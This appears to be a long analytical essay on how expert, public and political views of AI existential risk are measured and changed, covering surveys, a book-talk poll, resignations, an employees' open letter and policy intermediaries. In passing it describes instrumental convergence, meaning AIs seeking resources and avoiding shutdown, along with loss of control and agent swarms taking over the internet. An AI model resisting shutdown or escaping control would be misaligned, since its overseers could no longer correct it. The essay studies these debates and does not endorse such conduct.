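The experts' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two clusters disagree over premise 2 of the optimist's argument.

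The tool cluster knew less about AI safety. Among the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the argument about AIs seeking resources and avoiding shutdown) or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The more familiar people were with the idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

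Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But the same correlation would appear if people who already feared AI were more likely to study the subject or take a job in it.

Safety researchers could well account for most of the link between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that AI risks are overstated. They made up about 9% of Field's sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his survey. On the 1-to-5 scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on Field's 0-to-4 scale, those two gaps alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, assuming a typical spread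 of answers. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show whether they account for most of the link.

However, the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that worry comes from ignorance of engineering.

If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, teaching people the arguments should reduce it. Field's passages and the eight-week collaboration both barely reduced it, though five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a literature. Field is probably right that ignorance explains some people's scepticism. In Gates's interviews, 30 researchers who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the argument for it at some point in the conversation. Andreessen and Kaplan, however, have already come across the argument and reject it.

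### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

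*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely audience members thought AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which for a single person would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

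| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is clear for the first three groups but doubtful for the experts. Even if each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as members of the well-read group, there would be about a one in 12 chance that none of the ten moved up. The two who moved down could have done so for many reasons. Kestin and Soares call the result tentative.

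Several features of the survey make it hard to say what caused the changes. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 57% already put the risk at 40% or more, so few can have been technology optimists. There was no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an hour with a different speaker or no speaker. Although the survey was anonymous, people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

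Answers to the familiarity question may also be skewed, because people gave them only after the talk. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and someone who heard nothing new that they had known a lot. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if the groups started with the same knowledge.

People also became more confident in their estimates, and the newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really revised their views. It could equally have come from hearing one well-prepared case before the best replies to it. An hour with a speaker like Kaplan might have left the same newcomers just as confident that the risk was small.

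The survey is weak evidence against Field's theory that ignorance causes scepticism. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't. If the theory were right, the newcomers should have given lower estimates. The evidence is weak because the audience at an evening talk about extinction probably includes few people who are both ignorant of the arguments and dismissive of the risk.

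### Headlines and frightening articles

Larger experiments on the general public provide better comparisons. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. So even a headline can have some effect, at least briefly. Participants remained much more worried about the present harms.

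In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms.

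Those readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and about 37 for confidence in safety testing. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that views changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

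Some of the change in readers' views on safety testing may have come from the questions themselves, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the same ones in the same order. Readers became gloomier about AI, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more likely to believe that people will lose control of it, which is the claim on which most of the argument about existential catastrophe depends.

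Worry may not lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They work mostly in campaigning and communications, so they were looking for messages that prompt action rather than more accurate estimates of risk.

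They also used a survey in five countries to identify groups that might respond to messages about everyday harms. One group, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", is the closest match in these experiments to technology optimists. But a person can like technology and still want governments to control it, and willingness to campaign about children's safety is also weak evidence of someone's P(doom).

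Another experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared respondents by how they already saw AI. Those who considered it more of a risk than an opportunity much more strongly preferred regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. Respondents on the left and right differed only modestly over whether governments or companies should do the regulating. The experiment measured preferences at one moment and didn't try to change respondents' views of the risk.

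### Whether committed people ignore evidence

Andreessen's optimism is tied to his politics, which may make him harder to persuade. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives resist evidence more than liberals, people at both extremes resist it more than moderates, or everyone resists it about equally. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of all three theories to design a fair test. The group listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but agreed on only one, how far people shift their views towards new evidence.

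In two studies in 2022, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. The statements came in pairs. In one pair, the first statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each person rated one statement from each pair, saw evidence for it that the researchers attributed to a source such as a university, and then rated it again.

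On every topic, most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by about 20 points on average and conservatives by about 18. Across both studies, people who were one standard deviation more politically extreme than average moved only 1 to 1.5 points less. The team still disagreed about which theory the results supported, but agreed that such small differences were of doubtful practical use.

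Some people consistently updated more than others, and these personal differences accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Politics didn't help much in identifying the people who updated more. Bowes and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that moderate libertarians, who are liberal on social questions and conservative on economic ones, might be the least rigid of all. It would be interesting to test this on technology optimists, some of whom fit that description.

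These results make it harder to dismiss a group as unreachable because of its ideology, but they don't show that one good report would change an investor's mind about AI. The participants judged narrow factual claims and had no money or reputation at stake. Someone can also accept that the economy grew faster under the other party and still vote as before.

### Briefing lawmakers

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes trying to persuade people who have something at stake. She works for ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. Between late 2024 and May 2025, she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and she estimates that 80–85% of the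 parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI.

One in three of the lawmakers then publicly backed a ControlAI statement that accepted the concern about extinction and called for targeted regulation. Public backing is a more demanding test than a survey answer, because a politician may have to defend it to voters and colleagues. García Martínez counts public support and introductions to colleagues because politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time.

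Her account is a campaign group's testimony about its own work. Nobody measured the lawmakers' views beforehand or compared them with the views of lawmakers who had no briefing. Those who accepted an invitation may already have been worried. She also showed them polls in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, so some may have signed because the position was popular. As evidence of the danger, she showed them a list of the scientists and company heads who had signed a warning about extinction, so her success may depend on whose names were on it.

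Officials' opinions can also shift for reasons unrelated to briefings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came into wide use. Support for regulating AI rose significantly. A majority of Republicans now supported regulation too, though they remained less favourable than Democrats. A campaigner who visited local officials that year could easily have attributed the change to those visits.

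ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings at little extra expense. It can't meet every lawmaker at once, so it could choose at random who gets the first meetings. Before the second set of meetings begins, it could send every lawmaker the same written request for support and compare the responses of those it has briefed with those still waiting.

A belief that García Martínez encountered would be worth testing in the same way. A parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. She writes that when people are asked whether boards always work perfectly, most quickly see that they don't. A lawmaker could change their mind about this one step in the optimist's argument without accepting anything Soares says about superintelligence.

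### New arguments and old ones

Newcomers may revise their views more than experts because more of the evidence is new to them, which is a simpler explanation than greater open-mindedness. A piece of evidence should change someone's estimate only once. An expert who had already read Soares's book and weighed its argument had no reason to revise anything when Soares repeated it at Harvard. Bowes and colleagues, by contrast, gave committed partisans findings that most had probably never seen, and most of the partisans revised their views. Testing whether people with settled views are closed-minded therefore requires showing them something new, such as an unpublished report on an AI incident, after asking what they expect it to contain.

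The same explanation suggests that newcomers' new estimates may be fragile, because they have heard only one side and the replies will also be new to them. A researcher could test this by having half of a group hear Soares first and a sceptic second, and the other half hear them in the opposite order. Similar final estimates in both halves would suggest that people were weighing the arguments. If each half ended up closer to the view of the last speaker it heard, a poll taken as people left would mostly reflect who had spoken most recently.

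Nobody has checked whether the changes in these studies last. Field, Kestin and Soares, Hou and colleagues, and Bowes and colleagues all took both measurements in one session. Gates waited for months but asked people to judge for themselves whether they had changed. Evidence about action is also weak. It consists of what Gates's researchers said they had done at work and the signatures that ControlAI collected, and neither had a comparison group. None of these studies selected technology optimists, or followed anyone long enough to see whether a higher estimate of the risk affected what they built, funded or voted for.

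## Whose warnings are believed

Few of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed could check the technical case for AI risk, but all of them could see who had signed a warning about it. Most people have to judge AI risk partly by who is warning them. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have defined credibility as a listener's judgement of a speaker's competence and honesty. In an experiment from that time, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines changed more minds when students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it than when they thought it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The difference had disappeared four weeks later.

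A credible speaker can still be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the technique behind today's AI and had no evident reason to lie, said it was "completely obvious" that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, according to *Leaders Need to Stop Pretending They Can Predict the Future* (2026), the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists and the United States about 10% more. Hinton's forecast depended on how hospitals work as well as on how well software reads scans, and he was an expert only on the software.

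Listeners could try to ignore the speaker and judge the argument. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that they need only three facts: AI already surpasses people in important fields, companies are improving it fast, and nobody knows how to reliably keep it in line with human goals. Listeners can check the first two themselves, but for the third they mostly have to trust people who work on the problem.

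### How much a warning should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that the risk from AI is high. An employee then resigns, gives up money and warns the public. To find the likelihood ratio, the listener divides the probability that the employee would do this if the risk is high by the probability that they would do it if the risk is low.

| Who gives the warning | Chance if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
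|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who resigns and gives up money | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 24% |
| Executive who might gain from hype | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | about 7% |
| Campaigner who would warn in any case | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 5% |

The listener starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the world is dangerous. The employee's resignation raises them to 6 to 19, or 24%, while the executive's warning raises them only to 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. The executive is twice as likely as the employee to speak up in a dangerous world, but the executive's warning is weaker evidence because it is also common in a safe world. The campaigner may be honest, and even right, but the listener learns nothing from hearing the warning again.

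These are probabilities that the risk is high, which differ from P(doom). If "high" means a 20% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 0.1%, the listener's P(doom) starts at about 1.1% and rises to 4.9% after the resignation, or to 1.6% after the executive's warning.

The employee's figures assume that the listener had this person in mind beforehand. In practice, people hear about whoever happens to resign. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if the risk is low. The chance that at least one will do so is then above 99%, so a single resignation is almost no evidence of high risk. If a high risk makes each researcher six times as likely to resign this way, the public should expect about 30 such resignations a year instead of five. The number of people who leave is therefore much more informative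 than how dramatic one departure was.

### Two resignations

Hinton left Google in 2023. Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton wanted to be freer to talk about the dangers. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Leaving removed one reason to doubt his honesty, since he no longer had an employer to protect. He was also criticising his own life's work, which scientists seldom do without a reason. But he was 75 and might soon have retired whatever he thought of AI, so the resignation itself adds little support to his warnings.

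Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested.

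Coxon's credibility varies between the claims in his warning. He had direct knowledge of what his colleagues believe, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly confirmed that part. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which an employee gains little by admitting.

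Coxon's work also qualifies him to say how fast models are improving, but it gives him no special authority on whether or how a superintelligence would kill people. According to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report, he conceded that specific scenarios are very hard to convey and that he needed to work on explaining them. Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned why a junior researcher's opinion should carry such weight. His complaint is fair for the claim about extinction, but less fair for the claim about what researchers say to each other, which a junior researcher can hear as well as anyone.

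Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to. Someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to admit the first point, so the admission makes him more believable, though it also makes his accusation milder. The stock he lost is also good evidence that he meant what he said. But he gained an enormous audience, and the public heard of him only because he was the one who resigned. A listener should probably use a likelihood ratio well below the 6 used for the hypothetical employee.

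### A thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn of "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the most advanced AI development, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

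The signatures on the letter, like Borretti's small observations about people deferring to AI, are not independent evidence. The signatories work in the same few buildings, see the same test results, read the same essays and know which of their colleagues have signed, so one shared mistake could have persuaded them all. Treating each signature as separate evidence leads to absurd results. Suppose an employee is only 1% more likely to sign if the risk is high than if it is low. If the 1,171 signatures on one version of the letter were independent, they would multiply the odds that the risk is high by about 115,000 and raise a listener's estimate from 5% to 99.98%. The letter also doesn't show how many employees read it and chose not to sign.

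Some signatures are more informative than others. Signing took little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed and the company endorsed the letter. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed, and Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that on the same day his own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked predictions of AI doom and centralised regulation as the greater danger. A few dozen signatures from companies with different interests and evidence could reasonably persuade a listener more than several hundred more from Anthropic.

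The signatories also agreed on less than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the wording because people could sign without accepting a particular view of the risk or believing that the time for a slowdown had come. He also concludes that many of the companies' employees are "terrified", but a signature on a letter worded this way cannot show that. In comments published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while Laura Weidinger of Google says only that people should be deliberate about introducing a technology that may matter as much as electricity. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect AI to take over much of AI research soon, but much weaker evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

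### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Warnings like this from company heads attract two suspicions. One is that they serve as advertising, because a product described as dangerous also sounds powerful enough to be useful to businesses. The other is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to their own advantage. *Making AI safer is not impossible*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asking whether a few dominant companies should set the rules for everyone. Sacks argues that companies that want to slow down can do so themselves, so when they ask for government intervention they are asking for protection from competitors.

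Amodei replies that competition law could treat an agreement to slow down as illegal collusion, so the companies need at least a waiver. This answers Sacks on collective restraint, but it doesn't explain why a company that thinks it is endangering everyone doesn't stop on its own. The usual answer is that less careful rivals would take its place, which may be true but is also convenient for the company.

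Alexander considers both suspicions "clearly false". He first points to experts with no financial interest in warning about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, turned to activism in 2023. LeCun isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts warnings because of financial interest should discount reassurance for the same reason.

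Alexander's second reply is that company heads were worried about AI risk before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about AI risk strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of an arms race. Wanting to sell Anthropic's products can't have caused a belief he held years before they existed, but it could still affect how loudly he expresses that belief and which laws he asks for.

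If Amodei was discussing these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2013, as this reply says, their warnings partly share a source, and a listener should not count them as independent discoveries. Several of the former employees Alexander lists also have connections to this circle. Paul Christiano, for example, worked with Amodei on OpenAI's safety team and wrote a paper with him. The survey is better evidence on this point because most of its respondents were outside that circle.

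Another way to check a warning is to look at what happens after it. Companies that advertise danger can lose sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so they burden Anthropic and spare its smallest competitors. But Amodei has also pushed hard for controls on chip sales to China, which would hold back foreign rivals at little expense to Anthropic. A sceptic therefore does better to examine each proposal than to look for one motive behind all of them.

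### Testing the argument from track record

Bregman, who came to fear AI partly by comparing forecasters' records, tells readers to believe the group that has repeatedly been right, however strange its claims. This method is sensible in principle, but other writers have used it to reach the opposite conclusion by choosing different forecasts.

| Writer | Forecasts chosen | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
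| Bregman | Zitron's failed predictions about AI's limits, Kokotajlo's successful ones about its growth | Believe the people who are worried |
| Sharp | Amodei's past alarms | Don't treat AI leaders as authorities |
| Miron | People who dismissed home computers, the internet and the iPhone, and the automation panic of the 1960s | Predictions of catastrophe exaggerate harm |

The journalist Andrew Sharp's *Some of All Fears* (2026) lists three of Amodei's warnings. In 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. In 2025 he warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He has also put the chance that AI will have a catastrophic effect on civilisation at 10–25%. Only the first warning has clearly failed, since OpenAI later released the whole model and no disaster followed. Amodei's jobs forecast was for one to five years,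 so it is too early to judge. The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that his 10–25% estimate was wrong.

Most of Miron's examples in *Will AI Destroy the World?* support Bregman instead. The founder of a computer company said in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home, and Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, gave the iPhone no chance in 2007. Both underestimated a technology, as Zitron did, rather than predicting a catastrophe. Only the automation panic fits Miron's conclusion. Openparliament.ca records a fairer summary that Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave Canadian parliamentarians. He said that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but that the danger from nuclear weapons was real.

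Bregman's claim that the world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario comes from AI Futures, the organisation Kokotajlo leads. The claim may be correct, but a forecaster shouldn't assess his own forecast. Bregman also cites some outside evidence from METR, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

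Counting forecasts can also overstate the evidence. Bregman himself says the people who were right a decade ago had made one bet, that AI would keep improving. If it does, a dozen predictions about chatbots and agents may come true together. Zitron kept betting that AI had peaked, so many of his 25 misses probably share one cause as well. The comparison is therefore closer to a single test than to dozens, and it concerns forecasts of AI's capabilities rather than of catastrophe.

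A fairer test requires choosing forecasters by a rule that ignores their results. Luu, who scored Zitron, did this in another study by taking the futurists on a Wikipedia list and examining predictions old enough to check. Scoring should also account for confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Most pundits give no probabilities, so scorers must guess how sure they were, and those guesses will vary with whether the scorer is hostile or friendly to the pundit.

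### Whether alarm caused the backlash

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blames some of the public disbelief on the people who warned most loudly. At the peak of concern in 2023–2024, he writes, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often on social media. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme action. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a cultural dispute, so that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

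The timing fits only loosely. Optimists were already hostile by June 2023, when Andreessen compared the AI risk movement to a cult and Fortune (2023) published a complaint that people were painting too bleak a picture with little evidence of a coming "machine apocalypse". Hinton had resigned the month before, so they could have been reacting to warnings from respected scientists as much as to sensational ones from strangers. Amodei offers another explanation in the same essay: AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, and that much money makes even simple restraints hard to impose. He notes that the public remained very concerned while policymakers did not. If sensational language had discredited the subject, the public, who saw most of that language, should have lost interest as well.

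Sharp's essay suggests that careful speakers don't escape the backlash either. Ten days after Coxon's resignation, he urged people to treat AI leaders as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". His main targets were Amodei, who had asked for sober language, and Hubinger, who had said that current models were no threat to human survival. Sharp grants that such people are sincere but doubts their competence, because he thinks they live in an echo chamber in San Francisco and know little of the world outside it. This is a cruder version of the argument about signatures from one circle, and it has some force. But he accepts that self-improving AI will probably exist soon, if it doesn't already, so he still relies on the same people's expertise about capability.

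JD Vance, the US vice president, distinguished more sharply between Amodei's honesty and the policy he was asking for. The Tribune's *Don't build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* quotes him in September as saying that everyone he knows considers Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's request is "not about regulatory capture". He still rejected the request, saying that people who think they are building Frankenstein's monster should stop and give other companies the tools to defend themselves. His advice to stop ignores the letter's point that one company's restraint doesn't restrain its rivals, but his call for defensive tools is closer to Buterin's position than his tone suggests.

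IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that Vance still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep America ahead of China. President Trump was much more dismissive the same week, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, reads Vance's half-sceptical stance as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. If Galbraith is right, Vance's words are poor evidence of what he believes about AI. Opinions also cross party lines. Franzen, who always votes Democrat, wrote that Trump was right not to overreact to fears of doom.

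### Whether optimists trust a fellow optimist

Optimists have a good reason to listen more closely to a warning from another optimist, apart from liking people with similar views. Suppose a committed optimist has a 10% chance of warning the public if the risk is high, and a 1% chance if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a listener who initially saw a 5% chance that the risk is high should raise that to about 34% after hearing the warning. By the same reasoning, a campaigner becoming less worried would be unusually good evidence that the risk is low.

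It is unclear whether optimists behave this way. The closest evidence that they do comes from the eight-week collaboration, where sceptics predicted that they would follow other superforecasters and ignore alignment researchers. But those sceptics were not technology optimists, and they were predicting their own reactions.

The cases from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. Amodei has written at length about the good that AI could do, and he opens his warnings with these benefits, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the most frustrating thing about the warnings. Stressing the benefits did not win over Sharp or Trump. Franzen, a lifelong believer in technology, knew of the insiders' warnings and remained unconvinced. Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did endorse Amodei's call to slow down. However, Metz and Ghaffary,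 in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that Altman and Hassabis had called for an international watchdog before the July letter, so their support doesn't show that Amodei changed their minds.

These are a handful of prominent people, most of whom had taken a public position before they heard the warning. Optimists with no public position to defend may respond differently. Hovland and Weiss's method would be a good way to test this. Researchers would give these optimists the same warning, attributed to either a technology investor or a safety campaigner, and ask for their P(doom) before and after, then again a month later, when the effect of the name may have worn off.

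## Roles that connect the AI industry with government

A lawmaker who believes a warning about AI still has to turn it into a rule. Most of the people who understand advanced models well enough to help are employed by the companies the rule would apply to. Intermediaries bring this knowledge to government, but they also have their own interests, and some want fewer rules.

### Four theories of who succeeds

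A boundary organisation answers to two communities, such as science and government, and produces work both can use. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out Guston's three criteria. People from both communities take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them. The organisation is separately accountable to each side. It also helps them create things that each can use for its own purposes. For example, a scientist can use a patent to prove who made a discovery first, while a politician can count the same patent as a sign that research money was well spent. Guston judges success by whether the organisation satisfies both sides.

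The Health Effects Institute came close to this design. In the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. Each side agreed to contribute about $3 million to the institute's budget, and the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox chaired its independent board. A separate committee reviewed each study, and the institute published the committee's criticisms alongside the results. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found the research excellent but often late and not relevant enough, which suggests that the institute served scientists better than regulators.

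The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, is a harder case for the theory. Members of both parties sat on its board, so it had to produce analysis that either party could use, and it won respect as a neutral body. A new Republican majority still closed the office in 1995, mainly to show that it was cutting spending.

Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, sorts individual experts by how they affect a politician's range of choices. An issue advocate narrows the range, often to one option. An honest broker clarifies or widens it, much as a travel website lists flights without recommending one. The politician then chooses according to "his or her own preferences and values" (Pielke, quoted in Adler, *Devaluing Science*, 2007). Pielke considers open advocacy healthy, but he objects to stealth advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific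 finding. He also thinks expert bodies that slip into advocacy may lose their legitimacy. His theory is therefore about keeping the public's trust rather than getting policies adopted.

Pielke doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated issue, and recommends committees instead. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* presents the political scientist Charles Lindblom's alternative, a "thoughtful partisan" who admits to serving particular interests but still tries to help solve the common problem. That standard is more realistic for AI, where most people with current knowledge have an employer or funder who wants something from government.

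The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term policy entrepreneur for someone, inside or outside government, who invests time, energy, reputation or money in a policy in the hope of a later return. In his theory, such people succeed when people are paying attention to a problem, a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable. According to the Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, proposals do better if they are feasible, affordable, popular and in line with decision-makers' values.

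Interactional expertise, an idea from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise in it. Collins acquired it in gravitational-wave physics by spending years among physicists. When specialists compared his written answers to technical questions with a physicist's, they couldn't reliably tell which were his. If Collins and Evans are right, an intermediary needs more than a few briefings but doesn't need to be able to train a model.

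These theories can lead to different judgements of the same person. A lobbyist who openly campaigns to defeat a safety bill and succeeds is a successful policy entrepreneur and, for Pielke, a legitimate advocate. But the lobbyist doesn't act as a boundary organisation, because only the client can fire them. Kingdon's theory is probably the best of the four for predicting who gets their way, but it doesn't predict whether the resulting policy will be good.

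### One proposal, three vocabularies

Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) describes Silicon Valley and Washington as often speaking different languages. Speaking both largely means knowing what each side needs to find out before it will agree to a proposal, such as one for developers to let a government institute test their most powerful models before release.

| Question | Engineer | Company lawyer | Legislator |
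|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | How do we count training computation, and is a modified model a new one? | Does the rule cover us, and from what date? | Does it spare startups in my district? |
| What does the tester get? | Which version, with or without its safeguards, and for how long? | Who sees our secrets, and what can they publish? | Does the institute have the staff and money? |
| What does a good result mean? | The tests did not bring out the listed abilities. | Does it protect us if someone sues? | Can I tell voters the model is safe? |
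| What if the result is bad? | What do we fix, and how do we retest? | Can the institute block the release, and can we appeal? | Who decides, and who takes the blame? |

The third row is the easiest to mistranslate. Rob Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalls that staff at the US AI Safety Institute repeatedly had to explain that they did not certify models as safe. They ran a narrow set of tests for specific dangers, and a model that passed could still do harm in ordinary use. An intermediary who lets a legislator believe that "passed" means "safe" will find it easier to win support for the proposal, but the legislator will feel misled after the first accident.

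A company's lawyer also has to worry about promises that its engineers consider harmless. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If an engineer tells a friendly official that the company tests every model, the engineer may think this just describes normal practice, but the lawyer will treat it as a statement that an investigator could later compare with the company's records.

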